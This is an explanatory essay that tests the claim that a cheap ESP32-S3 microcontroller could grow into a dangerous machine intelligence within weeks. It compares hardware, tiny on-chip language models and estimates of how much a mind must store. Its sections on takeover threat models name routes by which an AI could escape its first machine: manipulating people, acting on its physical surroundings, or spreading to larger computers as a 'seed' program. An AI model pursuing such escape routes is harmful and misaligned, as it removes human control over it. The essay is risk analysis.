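# Could a dangerous machine intelligence arise on a microcontroller within weeks?

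## The claim that a tiny computer could become dangerous in weeks

AI takeover is the possibility that an artificial intelligence escapes human control and gains so much power that people can no longer stop it. Most people who study it imagine it starting in a data centre, a warehouse of specialised chips costing billions of dollars, because that is where companies build their strongest AI systems. Others think the program matters much more than the hardware, and that a good enough program would be dangerous on very modest equipment. The most extreme version of this view is that a microcontroller, a single-chip computer that costs a few dollars and that manufacturers build into appliances and sensors, could grow into something like Skynet, the hostile machine intelligence of the *Terminator* films, within weeks.

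A dangerous machine intelligence here means a system that can plan and do research at least as well as a skilled human, and can act on its plans against human opposition. This definition excludes an ordinary computer worm, however much damage it does, and a faulty thermostat that burns down a house.

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge table of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training is the computation that sets those numbers from data or practice, and inference is running the model afterwards. A language model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and does a round of arithmetic on its parameters for every new token. Engineers count that arithmetic in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers, and measure a machine's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Quantization shrinks a model by storing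 each parameter with fewer bits, which loses some accuracy. A billion parameters take 2 GB at 16 bits each and 500 MB at 4 bits.

The argument that dangerous AI requires data centres rests mostly on the computation needed for training. Richard Ngo, who works on AI governance, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about AI, briefly discussed a well-known estimate of that computation in a conversation published in February 2022. The estimate is based on the human brain and past trends in neural networks. It assumes a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters, 10^16 operations per training step and 10^13 steps, so training takes 10^29 operations. Yudkowsky rejects this method because he thinks brains and AI systems work too differently for a figure for one to be a guide to the other. But if even a much smaller version of the estimate is right,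 only a handful of companies could build a dangerous system.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steve Byrnes, a safety researcher who expects future AI to work more like a brain, guessed that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance see today's language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. He disagrees with them, and remarked that they tend to imagine five giant firms with enormous data centres.

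In *Terminator 2*, Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, begins to learn "at a geometric rate", and becomes self-aware 25 days later, at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August, according to an Associated Press article carried by the news station WTOP (2026). Skynet then attacks Russia to provoke a counterstrike on the United States, and three billion people die.

A film script isn't evidence, and Skynet is also a poor illustration of a dangerous microcontroller. It is a military computer network that humans have already put in charge of strategic defence, so it doesn't need to break in anywhere. The "geometric rate" fits badly too. Something that doubles every day for 25 days grows by a factor of about 33 million, but that growth needs a source. A network might grow by taking over more machines, but a microcontroller has the same memory and clock speed on day 25 as on day 1, so unless its program spreads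 to other machines, only the program can improve.

### The chip and its rivals

The ESP32-S3, made by the Chinese company Espressif, is a good test case. It is cheap and very common, has Wi-Fi, and can already run a toy language model. Espressif's *ESP32-S3 Datasheet* lists two processor cores running at up to 240 MHz and 512 KB of SRAM, the fast memory inside the chip. One variant adds 8 MB of PSRAM, a slower working memory, in the same package. The *ESP32-S3-WROOM-1 ESP32-S3-WROOM-1U Datasheet*, for a ready-made module built around the chip, lists up to 16 MB of flash storage, which keeps its contents when the power is off. A well-equipped board therefore has about 24 MB of memory and storage combined.

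The chip's speed in FLOP/s has to be estimated. Its two cores each run at 240 million cycles per second, for a total of 4.8 × 10^8, so it would manage about half a billion operations per second if each core finished one floating-point operation per cycle. Real programs spend many cycles fetching numbers from memory, which lowers the figure. The chip's vector instructions can raise it by applying one operation to a whole row of numbers, and Espressif's *ESP32-S3* product page recommends them for neural networks. A 128-bit row holds sixteen 8-bit integers, so a quantized model could perform operations at well above the clock rate in bursts, provided its numbers are in the small internal memory. For a program that fills the whole 24 MB, a reasonable working range is 10^8 to 10^9 operations per second. This range is an assumption, not a measurement, and may be too low by a factor of about ten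 for some kinds of work.

The figures below compare the chip with other machines. Several come from *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* (2023), an essay in which Josh Cogliati tries to work out which computers are too weak to host a dangerous AI. The speed of the RTX 4090, a high-end graphics processor (GPU) for gaming PCs, comes from an earlier essay by Byrnes, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). The rest are round numbers, accurate to within a factor of ten at best.

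| Machine | Memory and storage | Operations per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64, 1982 home computer | 64 KiB | 2.5 × 10^4 | Cogliati |
| PC with an Intel 286 chip, 1980s | 16 MB at the very most, usually far less | about 10^6, on whole numbers | Round numbers |
| Home PC, 1995 | 8 to 16 MB, plus a hard disk of several hundred MB | 10^7 to 10^8 | Round numbers |
| ESP32-S3 | 512 KB SRAM, 8 MB PSRAM, 16 MB flash | 10^8 to 10^9 | Memory from Espressif, speed estimated |
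| Raspberry Pi 4B, a pocket-sized hobby computer | 4 GiB | 1.35 × 10^10 | Cogliati |
| High-end phone | 8 to 16 GB | about 10^12 | Round numbers |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 8.3 × 10^13 | Memory from Cogliati, speed from Byrnes |
| AI data centre with 100,000 chips | about 10 million GB | about 10^20 | Round numbers |

These are mostly peak speeds. A commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that the RTX 4090 reaches its listed speed only when multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers, and that other kinds of program would run slower. The gaps between the machines are so wide that this hardly matters. The RTX 4090 has about a thousand times the ESP32-S3's storage and something like 100,000 to a million times its speed. The data centre is about a million times faster than the RTX 4090.

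The microcontroller compares surprisingly well with the older machines in the table. It beats a 286 on every measure and is probably faster than a 1995 home PC, though the PC's hard disk held far more. Cogliati lists the Cray-1, a supercomputer of 1975, at 8 MiB and 160 million FLOP/s, which is about the same as the ESP32-S3. This matters because the boldest claims about small hardware are all about old machines.

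### Who has said anything like it

Nobody appears to have defended in print the literal claim that a microcontroller could become dangerous on its own within weeks, but people have defended parts of it.

The statement closest to this claim is Yudkowsky's, near the end of the exchange with Ngo. Ngo asked how much people could improve performance on existing hardware through better algorithms alone, and cited an OpenAI figure of 44-fold over seven years. Yudkowsky replied that for a superintelligence, "you can probably do human-equivalent human-speed general intelligence on a 286", perhaps with less fine motor control. When Ngo asked about human researchers instead, Yudkowsky said it would be no surprise if the limit of their ingenuity turned out to be running artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, on a home computer from 1995.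 Yudkowsky didn't know whether getting close to that limit would take a hundred years or a thousand.

If that is right, a finished human-level program could run on an ESP32-S3 with room to spare. But the claim is only about running such a program, not writing it. In the 286 version, a superintelligence has already written the program, so a dangerous machine intelligence exists before anyone switches on the small computer. In the 1995 version, human researchers write it over centuries, and one century is about 5,200 weeks. Neither version supports "weeks". The practical worry Yudkowsky described in the same conversation was also not about tiny chips. He feared a change in AI methods after which the great powers would have to lock down individual GPUs.

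The 286 claim is also only a remark, and Byrnes, who quotes it in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, knew of no written justification for it and gave two reasons to doubt it. One, which Byrnes had read elsewhere, is that processing live video takes at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame, which is already more than a 286 can do. Modest video of 640 by 480 pixels at 30 frames per second contains 9.2 million pixels per second, and a typical 286 ran at 6 to 12 million cycles per second, or roughly one cycle per pixel. But this objection mostly doesn't apply to the microcontroller, because the ESP32-S3 has about 50 cycles per pixel, and a system could be dangerous without vision, by reading text and writing code.

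A 286 can address at most 16 MB of memory, and Byrnes's hunch is that the world is too complicated for 16 MB of stored knowledge to support human-equivalent behaviour. Byrnes also suspects that such a slow chip couldn't make up for the shortage by working things out afresh whenever it needed them. The ESP32-S3 is much faster but has only slightly more memory, at 24 MB, so the objection about memory still applies.

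John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, had made a similar claim. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) answers common questions for lay readers, including whether computers are fast enough to be intelligent. McCarthy's opinion was that the machines of thirty years earlier "were fast enough if only we knew how to program them". He argued that when a computer needs a great deal of calculation to match a person at some task, its designers don't understand the mental mechanisms that do the task efficiently. His example was chess, where programs made up for their designers' lack of understanding with thousands or millions of times more computation.

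The Cray-1 dates from about thirty years before 2007, so on McCarthy's view the ESP32-S3 might just qualify. But McCarthy gave no calculation, and thought nobody could predict when human-level AI would come because the field needed fundamentally new ideas. McCarthy also said that an AI might raise itself to higher and higher levels by thinking about AI, but not from the level programs had then reached. Most of the progress since then has come from programs that use vastly more computation. That doesn't refute McCarthy's point about what is possible in principle, but it doesn't support the claim about tiny computers either.

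The "weeks" part of the claim comes from a different group. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes a scenario that was common in AI safety circles a decade or two ago, with Yudkowsky as its best-known advocate. A small team builds a "brain in a box in a basement", a system that runs on very little hardware and goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or maybe months. It does this through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the methods that produce AI, and the improved AI does so again. Byrnes still believes something close to this, but doesn't think it requires self-improvement, and expects that training a human-level system from scratch will take maybe a couple of weeks. However, Byrnes has in mind something like one gaming GPU, not a microcontroller. And those two weeks begin only after researchers have discovered a new kind of learning algorithm and made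 it run efficiently, which may take many years.

The microcontroller claim combines McCarthy's and Yudkowsky's claims about small hardware with Byrnes's claim about a short timescale, but none of the three makes the combined claim.

Cogliati also asks how weak a computer must be to be safe, and considers a Commodore 64 easily weak enough. Its 64 KiB can't hold an ordinary vocabulary of 20,000 words without compression, or a crude simulation of a block of matter ten molecules on a side, which needs about 72,000 bytes. In a later essay, *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans* (2025), Cogliati argues that 64 KiB of total storage is definitely too little for an AI that could gain independence, and 2 MiB very likely too little. The ESP32-S3 board has about twelve times the 2 MiB figure.

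A machine above the threshold for near-certain safety isn't necessarily dangerous, just as a dose above the proven-safe level isn't necessarily poisonous. Cogliati rates a machine of the Cray-1 class "probably safe" because programmers have had that much power on their desks since the late 1990s and no AGI has come of it. This argument is weaker than it looks, since they may not have known what to write. Still, in *Is it possible to prevent AGI?* Cogliati calls the estimates of Yudkowsky and Byrnes reasonable, and thinks that to be *sure* of preventing AGI, people might have to go back to the home computers of about 1985.

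### Three versions, four premises

People who argue about small hardware often have different claims in mind.

The on-chip claim, which is the literal one, is that the whole dangerous intelligence runs on the small device. Its knowledge is stored in those 24 MB, and those two cores do all its computation.

The seed claim requires less of the chip, because a small program only starts there and then grows by moving to larger computers, where the dangerous system ends up running. This is harder to dismiss, because a short program can do a lot on a big machine. In the 2023 essay, Cogliati guessed that 64 KiB of machine code would be more than enough for a program that trains and runs a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with room left for a simple simulator of classical physics. Such code would be nearly useless on a Commodore 64, but on a large and fast enough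 computer it might be the start of a more capable system. Cogliati also writes that an AI could get out of its first machine by manipulating people or its physical surroundings, or by taking over other computers, as viruses have done for decades.

In the remote claim, the device only relays messages to an intelligence that runs elsewhere. This is plainly possible, since the ESP32-S3 has Wi-Fi and any program on it can send a question to a large model and act on the answer. Cheap gadgets that hold clever conversations usually work this way. But the large model runs in a data centre, so the remote claim doesn't support the idea that small hardware is enough.

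With the remote claim set aside, four premises remain to test:

1. The mind fits in the storage, including whatever knowledge it can't work out again when needed.
2. It runs fast enough on the chip to matter. A system that takes a year over each decision won't outmanoeuvre anybody.
3. Somebody or something can find the program, or the chip can learn it, on that hardware and within weeks.
4. A program on the chip can reach larger machines and make use of them.

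The on-chip claim requires all of the first three premises. If a superintelligence in a data centre wrote a perfect 24 MB mind and loaded it onto a microcontroller, storage and speed would no longer be obstacles, but the claim would still be false because the danger would have arisen in the data centre. The seed claim depends on the fourth premise. It requires a starter program, though not a full mind, that fits and runs on the chip and is capable enough to escape it and grow.

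A program can also trade storage against speed. It can recompute facts to save memory or store answers to save time, but a microcontroller is short of both memory and speed.

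## What a microcontroller can run, and what capable AI systems run on

### The ESP32-S3 language model

In late July 2026 a Ukrainian developer who goes by slvDev published a language model that runs entirely on an ESP32-S3 board, with no connection to a server. It has 28.9 million parameters and takes up 14.9 MB at 4 bits each, so it only just fits in the board's 16 MB of flash. It writes 9.88 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read, according to TechRadar's *The next age of LLMs?*

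The earlier record for such a chip was about 260,000 parameters, in a model by Dave Bennett, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI developer runs 28.9-million-parameter model on $10 ESP32-S3 microcontroller*. That figure came from slvDev and is probably too low. *ESP32-S3 LLM Architecture Comparison*, a web page from no later than April 2026, describes language models for the same chip whose layer sizes imply about 6 million parameters. If those models ran, the jump to 28.9 million parameters was about fivefold, not a hundredfold.

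An ordinary language model of this size uses nearly all of its parameters for every token. That would be very slow on this board, because the model is far too big for the SRAM and nearly twice the size of the PSRAM. slvDev avoided this with Per-Layer Embeddings, a method from Google's Gemma 3n models that puts most of the parameters in a lookup table, with a row for every token at every layer of the network. The program needs only the current token's rows, so it can leave the table in slow storage and fetch a few rows at a time.

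slvDev's model card, *esp32-ai-tinystories*, gives enough detail to follow one token through the chip:

1. The program takes the latest token and fetches the 96 numbers that represent it from flash.
2. Those numbers pass through six layers of ordinary neural network, the "dense core". It has only about 556,000 parameters, and the program uses all of them for every token.
3. At each layer the program also fetches that token's row of 128 numbers from the big table in flash. The table has about 25 million parameters, 87% of the model, but six rows at 4 bits per number come to only 384 bytes, or about 450 with overheads.
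4. The output layer gives a score to each of the 25,353 tokens that could come next, and the program picks the highest. This step uses about 2.4 million parameters.

According to slvDev's current documentation in *esp32-ai*, PSRAM holds both the dense core and the output layer, while SRAM holds the intermediate results and a few small weights that the program uses many times per token. Some early descriptions put the dense core in SRAM instead.

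The first working version generated only 0.57 tokens per second, according to *Языковая модель с 28,9 млн параметров заработала на ESP32-S3* (2026), a news item on the Russian site Linux.org.ru that gives slvDev's name as Vyacheslav Serbov. slvDev then moved the output layer into PSRAM, rounded the intermediate results to 8 bits and split the work between the chip's two cores. The bottleneck now is reading the output layer from PSRAM, not reading from flash. *AI language model running on an ESP32-S3*, a post on the electronics forum Elektroda, puts the flash reads at 0.12 milliseconds per token, out of about 95 milliseconds of computation.

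These figures also allow a rough check on the chip's speed. The core and the output layer together have about 3 million parameters, and each needs one multiplication and one addition per token. That makes 6 million operations per token, or about 60 million per second. This is a little below the 10^8 to 10^9 assumed earlier, as expected for a program that spends much of its time waiting for memory.

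So "28.9 million parameters" makes the model sound more capable than it is. slvDev measured how much the big table helps by training a second model with the same core and no table. The table lowered perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next token, from 12.58 to 11.41. That is a real but modest gain for something that makes up seven eighths of the model, and it shrank by about three quarters with a smaller vocabulary of 4,096 tokens.

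The model writes short children's stories in simple English, with about the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old. slvDev trained it on a bigger computer, since the training file alone is 110 MB, using 300 MB of TinyStories, a collection of synthetic stories from Microsoft Research. Given "Once upon a time", the model continues with a mostly coherent story. It can't answer questions, follow instructions, write code or give facts. slvDev attributes this to the small size of the part of the model that does the reasoning, which the memory trick doesn't enlarge.

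### Other programs for tiny chips

slvDev has also made a model that does answer questions, provided they are about espresso. Barista has 8.9 million parameters and a dense core nearly three times the size of the story model's. Its model card, *esp32-ai-barista*, gives its speed as about 14 words per second. When slvDev asked why an espresso tasted bitter, it sensibly replied that the grind should be coarser. When slvDev asked what grind to use for a light roast, it declined, as if the question had been a request for a recipe. Its whole output vocabulary is 854 words and punctuation marks, with no digits, so it can't invent a precise setting. slvDev published no accuracy figures, because the test questions had influenced the choice of model.

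A 2.85-million-parameter model, *llmOS*, is narrower still and much more reliable. It runs on the same chip and turns a sentence such as "if the sensor on pin 1 goes high, turn off pin 2" into a rule that the board then carries out. The request "Make the house warm" returns an error by design. On 5,000 requests held back from training, the model got all but four exactly right. Much of this accuracy comes from ordinary code around the model, which at every step removes any token that couldn't lead to a valid rule.

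Hackaday's *Running Generative AI On An RP2350* (2026) describes a similar trade-off on a competing microcontroller. A developer named Tim got the RP2350 to generate a picture in about 20 seconds, using models that fit in 4 MB of flash, but the pictures are 128 pixels square and always show a human face.

One of these projects simulates part of a fruit fly's brain. Researchers have mapped the whole nervous system of a male fly, which has over 166,000 neurons according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. slvDev put 48,311 of them on the ESP32-S3, with 9.46 million connections. When a spider on the screen grows larger, the program stimulates the neurons that detect looming objects in a real fly. The signal spreads through the copied wiring to the neurons that trigger a jump, and the simulated fly leaps away. Nobody trained the network to do this. Each decision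 takes about 1.7 seconds, which would be too slow for a real fly to escape.

The smallest exact encoding of the fly's full wiring that slvDev found takes 24.49 MiB, which is too large for the board's roughly 14 MiB of free flash. An exact copy of a wiring diagram may be a very wasteful way to store what the fly can do, so this doesn't show that the chip is too small for a human-level mind. But the project doesn't support the on-chip claim either, since the wiring is fixed and the simulated fly learns nothing.

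The smallest example here is a character-name generator for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s games console. Emanuele Rodolà fitted it into the original *Dragon Warrior* and *Final Fantasy* games. According to Tom's Hardware, the model is 729 bytes and the code that runs it is about 140 bytes. A 27-by-27 table has 729 entries, enough to record how often each letter of the alphabet follows each other letter, with one extra symbol for the start or end of a name. Tom's Hardware calls this "real AI". That is a fair use of the term, but if a table of letter pairs counts as AI, almost any chip can run AI, and the ability to run it is no evidence of danger.

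Several chips can also share a model. Low-Zi-Hong's *ESP32s3-LLM-Cluster* describes seven ESP32-S3 chips that together run a model with 400 million parameters. Each parameter can take only three values and needs about 1.58 bits, so the model takes up roughly 80 MB, or 11 MB per chip. The model has 14 times as many parameters as slvDev's story model and is close to the size at which language models begin to hold a conversation.

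Espressif takes a different approach in its commercial products. Its *ESP Large Language Model (LLM) Solution* advertises language-model features "without running the LLM directly on the device", which is again a claim about using a remote model.

### What larger models need

Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters is a reasonable marker for roughly where models become able to hold a conversation, though there is no sharp threshold. In *Is it possible to prevent AGI?*, Cogliati suggests running it on an ordinary PC with about 4 GiB of memory. He thinks such local models seem at least as smart as a fifth grader in most conversations, and often as smart as an average adult. Even at 4 bits each, the Gemma model's parameters alone would take up 20 times the ESP32-S3 board's combined memory and storage.

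A model that converses better needs several gigabytes of memory. Tom's Hardware's *Jailbroken PS4 runs 9-billion-parameter AI model* describes how Leonardo Alegría ran Qwen3.5-9B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a PlayStation 4, a console released in 2013 with 8 GB of memory. Alegría fit the model into about 4.5 GiB, and it generates 31 to 39 tokens per second. With two small speech models added, a user can have a spoken conversation with it offline.

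Software work is a harder test because the model has to take many steps in a row without losing track of the task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download, is among the smaller models with good published results. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, at its highest effort setting, it solved 60.7% of SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real problems reported in open-source software. Smaller models may well do as much by now. At the same setting, gpt-oss-20b completed only 38% of a set of simulated airline customer-service tasks, so it is some way from being able to outwit people who oppose it.

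gpt-oss-20b is a "mixture of experts", which means that its parameters are divided into many blocks and the program picks a few blocks for each token. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, lists 20.9 billion parameters in total, of which 3.6 billion are active for any one token, and says that it runs in 16 GB of memory. On H100s, which are data-centre GPUs, it writes 178 tokens per second according to *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025).

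Cheap hardware can run this kind of model too. *Raspberry Pi 5 cluster runs Qwen3-30B-A3B at 15 tokens/s on CPU* (Mendoza, 2026) describes how the company Hellomatik ran a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on four Raspberry Pi 5 boards with 16 GB of memory each. The processors stalled for about half of their cycles, mostly because data didn't arrive from memory fast enough. slvDev had the same problem on a machine with a thousandth of the memory.

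The size of the models behind the best AI agents is harder to determine, because the companies that make them don't publish it. De Agostini (2026), in *Un LLM gira su un microcontrollore da meno di 10 dollari*, estimates that slvDev's model is about 10,000 times smaller than frontier models, which would give them some 300 billion parameters. That seems low for the largest. A trillion parameters at 8 bits each would take 1 TB of memory, which is about what a server with eight data-centre GPUs can hold. Such a server can do around 10^16 operations per second. This is the hardware needed to run the model at all, and one agent's share would be smaller because the server would normally serve many people at once.

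The table below gives the gap between each of these systems and the ESP32-S3 in powers of ten, so 3 means a thousandfold. Each speed except the last is the number of operations per second the model needs to run at its reported token rate, counting two operations per active parameter per token.

| System | Memory | Operations per second | Memory gap | Speed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slvDev's story model on the ESP32-S3 | 24 MB | 6 × 10^7 | 0 | 0 |
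| Gemma 3 1B on an old PC | 4 GiB | no reported rate | 2.2 | unknown |
| Qwen3.5-9B on a PlayStation 4 | 8 GB | 6 × 10^11 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b on H100s | 16 GB | 1.3 × 10^12 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B on four Raspberry Pi 5 boards | 64 GB | 9 × 10^10 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Frontier model on an eight-GPU server (a guess) | 1 TB | 10^16 at peak | 4.6 | 7 to 8 |

The board can run a model that writes children's stories, and a model that can fix software bugs needs less than a thousand times the board's memory. That isn't much of a barrier, because a memory card that holds all of gpt-oss-20b costs about as much as the microcontroller.

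### A 20-billion-parameter model on a memory card

With a card slot soldered on, an ESP32-S3 could run gpt-oss-20b from a memory card, even though the chip can't hold the whole model. It would read a block of parameters from the card, do the arithmetic on that block, discard it and read the next.

Per-Layer Embeddings wouldn't help here. slvDev's program could leave most of its model in flash because it needed only 450 bytes of it per token. gpt-oss-20b needs all 3.6 billion active parameters for every token, and at 4 bits each that is 1.8 GB of reading. (OpenAI's own release stores some of them at 16 bits, so someone would have to compress it further first.)

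The simplest way to wire up a card sends one bit at a time, at about 2 MB/s. At that rate, each token takes 15 minutes, so four weeks would yield about 2,700 tokens, or roughly 2,000 words.

Better wiring improves on this. Espressif's *SDMMC Host Driver* documentation gives the chip's limit for SD cards as four data lines at 40 MHz, which works out at 20 MB/s. It also allows eight lines to an eMMC chip, the kind of storage soldered into cheap phones, for a theoretical 40 MB/s. A 64 GB card reached 16 MB/s in the sample results of Espressif's *Storage performance benchmark example*, which apparently come from the older ESP32 chip. Adafruit's *SD Card Performance in CircuitPython* reports just over 7 MB/s for a good card, with code written in a slower but more convenient language.

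| Reading speed | Time per token | Tokens in four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 MB/s, simplest wiring | 15 minutes | 2,700 |
| 7 MB/s, Adafruit's measurement | 4.3 minutes | 9,400 |
| 16 MB/s, Espressif's sample result | 1.9 minutes | 22,000 |
| 20 MB/s, limit for SD cards | 1.5 minutes | 27,000 |
| 40 MB/s, limit for eMMC | 45 seconds | 54,000 |

The last two rows are probably too optimistic, because the arithmetic also takes time. Each token needs about 7 billion operations, which would take 7 to 70 seconds at the chip's assumed speed and two minutes at the speed slvDev's program achieved. The chip can compute on one block while it reads the next, so the slower task determines the time per token. About two minutes per token seems realistic for a well-made version.

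Working memory is not a serious obstacle. The intermediate results at any moment are a few thousand numbers, which fit easily in SRAM. The KV cache, the stored record of the text so far that a language model reads for each new token, is larger. For gpt-oss-20b it takes at most about 25 KB per token at 8 bits, so it would fill the 8 MB of PSRAM after about 300 tokens. The rest could go on the card. After 2,700 tokens the cache would total 66 MB, which adds less than 4% to the 1.8 GB that the chip already has to read for each token.

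The chip could also work on several texts at once, using each block of parameters for all of them before reading the next. Arithmetic would then become the limit. At 10^9 operations per second, the chip can do 2.4 × 10^15 operations in four weeks, enough for about 340,000 tokens no matter how efficiently it reads the parameters. Good use of its vector instructions might raise this several times over. An H100 setup running at 178 tokens per second produces 340,000 tokens in about half an hour, and the 2,700 tokens of the simplest version in 15 seconds.

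With a card attached, a microcontroller can run this capable model, and apart from small rounding differences it would write the same text as a data-centre GPU. But it would be too slow to finish anything in time to matter. A coding agent can easily use 30,000 tokens tracking down one bug. Producing them one after another would take the chip over five weeks at two minutes per token, and about ten months at fifteen.

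## How much stored information a dangerous intelligence needs

With a memory card, the microcontroller can store gpt-oss-20b and run it at about two minutes per token. But gpt-oss-20b may be a very wasteful way to store a mind, and a better program might fit into the board's own 24 MB. Whether one could depends on what information it must contain.

The learning program is the code that turns experience into knowledge, and it can be tiny. Cogliati guessed that 64 KiB would be enough to train and run a transformer. The knowledge, which in a neural network means the parameters, usually takes far more space than the code. Working memory holds what the system is currently processing, such as a language model's record of the text so far.

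The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four possibilities, or 2 bits, so the whole genome takes about 775 MB. Evolution seems to preserve only around a tenth of that, and this tenth has to specify the rest of the body as well as the brain, so the innate design of a human brain might fit in 24 MB. But a newborn baby has the whole genome and can't talk. An adult's abilities also depend on some twenty years of experience, and the genome contains nothing a person learns. The transformer code also leaves out what is learned, and an untrained transformer produces gibberish.

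For the seed claim, only the length of the learning program matters, because the program can learn on a larger machine. The on-chip claim also requires the learned knowledge to fit on the chip.

### Vocabulary and physics in 64 KiB

In *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, Cogliati argues that a Commodore 64 is safe and includes a thought experiment in which astronomers find an alien probe carrying programs and the plans for several computers to run them on. Humanity must decide which of the computers, if any, to switch on.

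Cogliati lists three escape routes. He reasons that one, manipulating people, probably takes some fluency in language, and that another, manipulating the physical surroundings, takes some ability to simulate them. A machine without enough storage for either ability would be much safer.

For language, he cites a list of 10,000 English words that takes up 75,880 bytes. That is half of an ordinary adult vocabulary, and even without definitions it does not fit in the 65,536 bytes of a 64 KiB machine. The 72,000 bytes for his block of matter come from storing nine 4-byte numbers for each of 1,000 molecules, once for the beginning state and once for the end state.

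Cogliati thinks it should be possible to prove that 512 KiB is also too little for fluent language. Language programs often represent the meaning of a word as a list of at least 100 numbers, and even at one byte per number, 512 KiB would hold only about 5,000 words. He believes 512 KiB would be enough for SHRDLU, an early program that could discuss a simulated set of toy blocks and had a vocabulary of fewer than 500 words, although his memory figures for it come to 450 to 630 KiB.

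The physics half of this argument is weak. Picking a lock doesn't require simulating molecules, and a rule such as "unsupported things fall" takes up a few bytes. The argument also doesn't cover taking over other computers, which requires neither chemistry nor conversation. The language half depends on compression, as Cogliati acknowledges, and there is a good estimate of how far compression can go.

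Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated how much an adult English speaker has learned about the language. They counted the bits needed to single out what the speaker knows from the plausible alternatives. Their best guess is 12.5 million bits, or about 1.5 MB:

- The sounds of 40,000 words and idioms take 400,000 bits. That is only 10 bits each, because the patterns in other words make most of a word predictable.
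- The meanings take 12 million bits, from 300 dimensions of meaning at about one bit per dimension for every word.
- A rough sense of how common each word is takes 80,000 bits.
- Grammar takes about 700 bits, and telling the sounds of English apart takes about 750.

At 10 bits per word, the forms of 20,000 words would take 25 KB and fit in a Commodore 64's 64 KiB of memory, but their meanings would not. Even the lowest estimate for the whole language, about 99 KB, is too big, and it assumes a learner who is born with all 40,000 concepts and only has to match them to words. So Cogliati is probably right about 64 KiB. His extension to 512 KiB, or 4.2 million bits, is plausible but far from proved, because that is about five times the lowest estimate but only a third of the best guess.

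These figures favour the on-chip claim for the ESP32-S3. Knowledge of English would take up about a tenth of its flash, and even the highest estimate, 5.1 MB, would fit, so language would not be what makes a mind too big for this chip.

### How much a person remembers

A capable mind also has to know things about the world, and a human adult is the obvious comparison. Estimates of how much an adult remembers differ enormously. The brain has about 10^14 synapses (connections between neurons), which would store 12.5 TB at one bit each.

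In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues for a figure about a thousand times smaller, at most around 10 GB. The argument goes by way of GPT-3, a large language model from 2020:

1. Engineers could probably squeeze GPT-3's 175 billion parameters into 100 GB without losing much.
2. GPT-3 knows perhaps 100 times as much grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip and entomology as any one person, so a person's knowledge of that kind takes about 1 GB.
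3. At least a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, seems to store mainly that kind of knowledge. If the rest is about as dense, the whole cortex stores about 10 GB.

As a check, Byrnes notes that a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate 10 GB, and that rate seems, if anything, too high. The brain would then have about a thousand synapses for each stored bit. Byrnes finds that believable because synapses also do the brain's computing, so a fact used in a thousand different calculations may need a thousand synapses. The visual cortex also has to learn to detect edges separately in each patch of the visual field, whereas an AI system can learn to do so once and apply it everywhere.

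The factor of 100 in the second step is a guess. A commenter objected that Byrnes assumed his conclusion, because nobody knew whether a 2022 language model held everything that human-level language requires. The objection is weaker now that a person can hold a spoken conversation with a language model running on a PlayStation 4 in about 4.5 GiB.

A different kind of evidence, the rate at which people act on information, points to a similar size. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second, although the senses take in at least a billion. If people store information no faster than they act on it, 80 years without sleep would yield at most 25 billion bits, or about 3 GB. Researchers dispute the figure of 10. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives 28 to 45 bits per second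 for reading and about 52 for cognition. At 50 bits per second, the total would be about 16 GB. Both totals depend on the assumption about storage, which could be wrong if the brain stores a lot of detail that people never use.

In June 2024 Byrnes added a correction saying he had become less sure of the 10 GB, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised 9,000 or even 12,000 books almost word for word. Those books would take up perhaps 3 GB as efficiently compressed English. But Peek also memorised phone books, which compress badly, and Byrnes didn't know whether Peek could have memorised books of random letters too. Byrnes now feels more comfortable with a limit of 100 GB. According to *Graceful forgetting* (2025), memory researchers are split on whether the brain keeps everything the senses deliver, and those who think it does would set a much higher limit.

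The psychologist Thomas Landauer reached a much lower estimate by working out how much people must have in memory to perform as they do on tests such as recognising pictures they have seen before. Mollica and Piantadosi report that his methods all gave around a billion bits, which is 125 MB. Other researchers have criticised his reasoning in detail, and he has replied.

| Stored information | Size | Multiple of the board's 24 MB |
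|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of English, Mollica and Piantadosi | 1.5 MB | 0.06 |
| Human memory, Landauer | 125 MB | 5 |
| Human genome | 775 MB | 32 |
| 80 years at 10 bits per second, from Zheng and Meister | 3 GB | 130 |
| Human memory, Byrnes in 2023 | at most 10 GB | 400 |
| Human memory, Byrnes in 2024 | at most 100 GB | 4,000 |
| One bit per synapse | 12.5 TB | 500,000 |

Byrnes's limits support his conclusion that a gaming PC has enough memory. In *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* (2026), Cogliati writes that he, Byrnes and Yudkowsky have all estimated that a high-end personal computer, or something weaker, can probably run AGI. "Something weaker" covers a wide range, with Yudkowsky's 286 at the low end.

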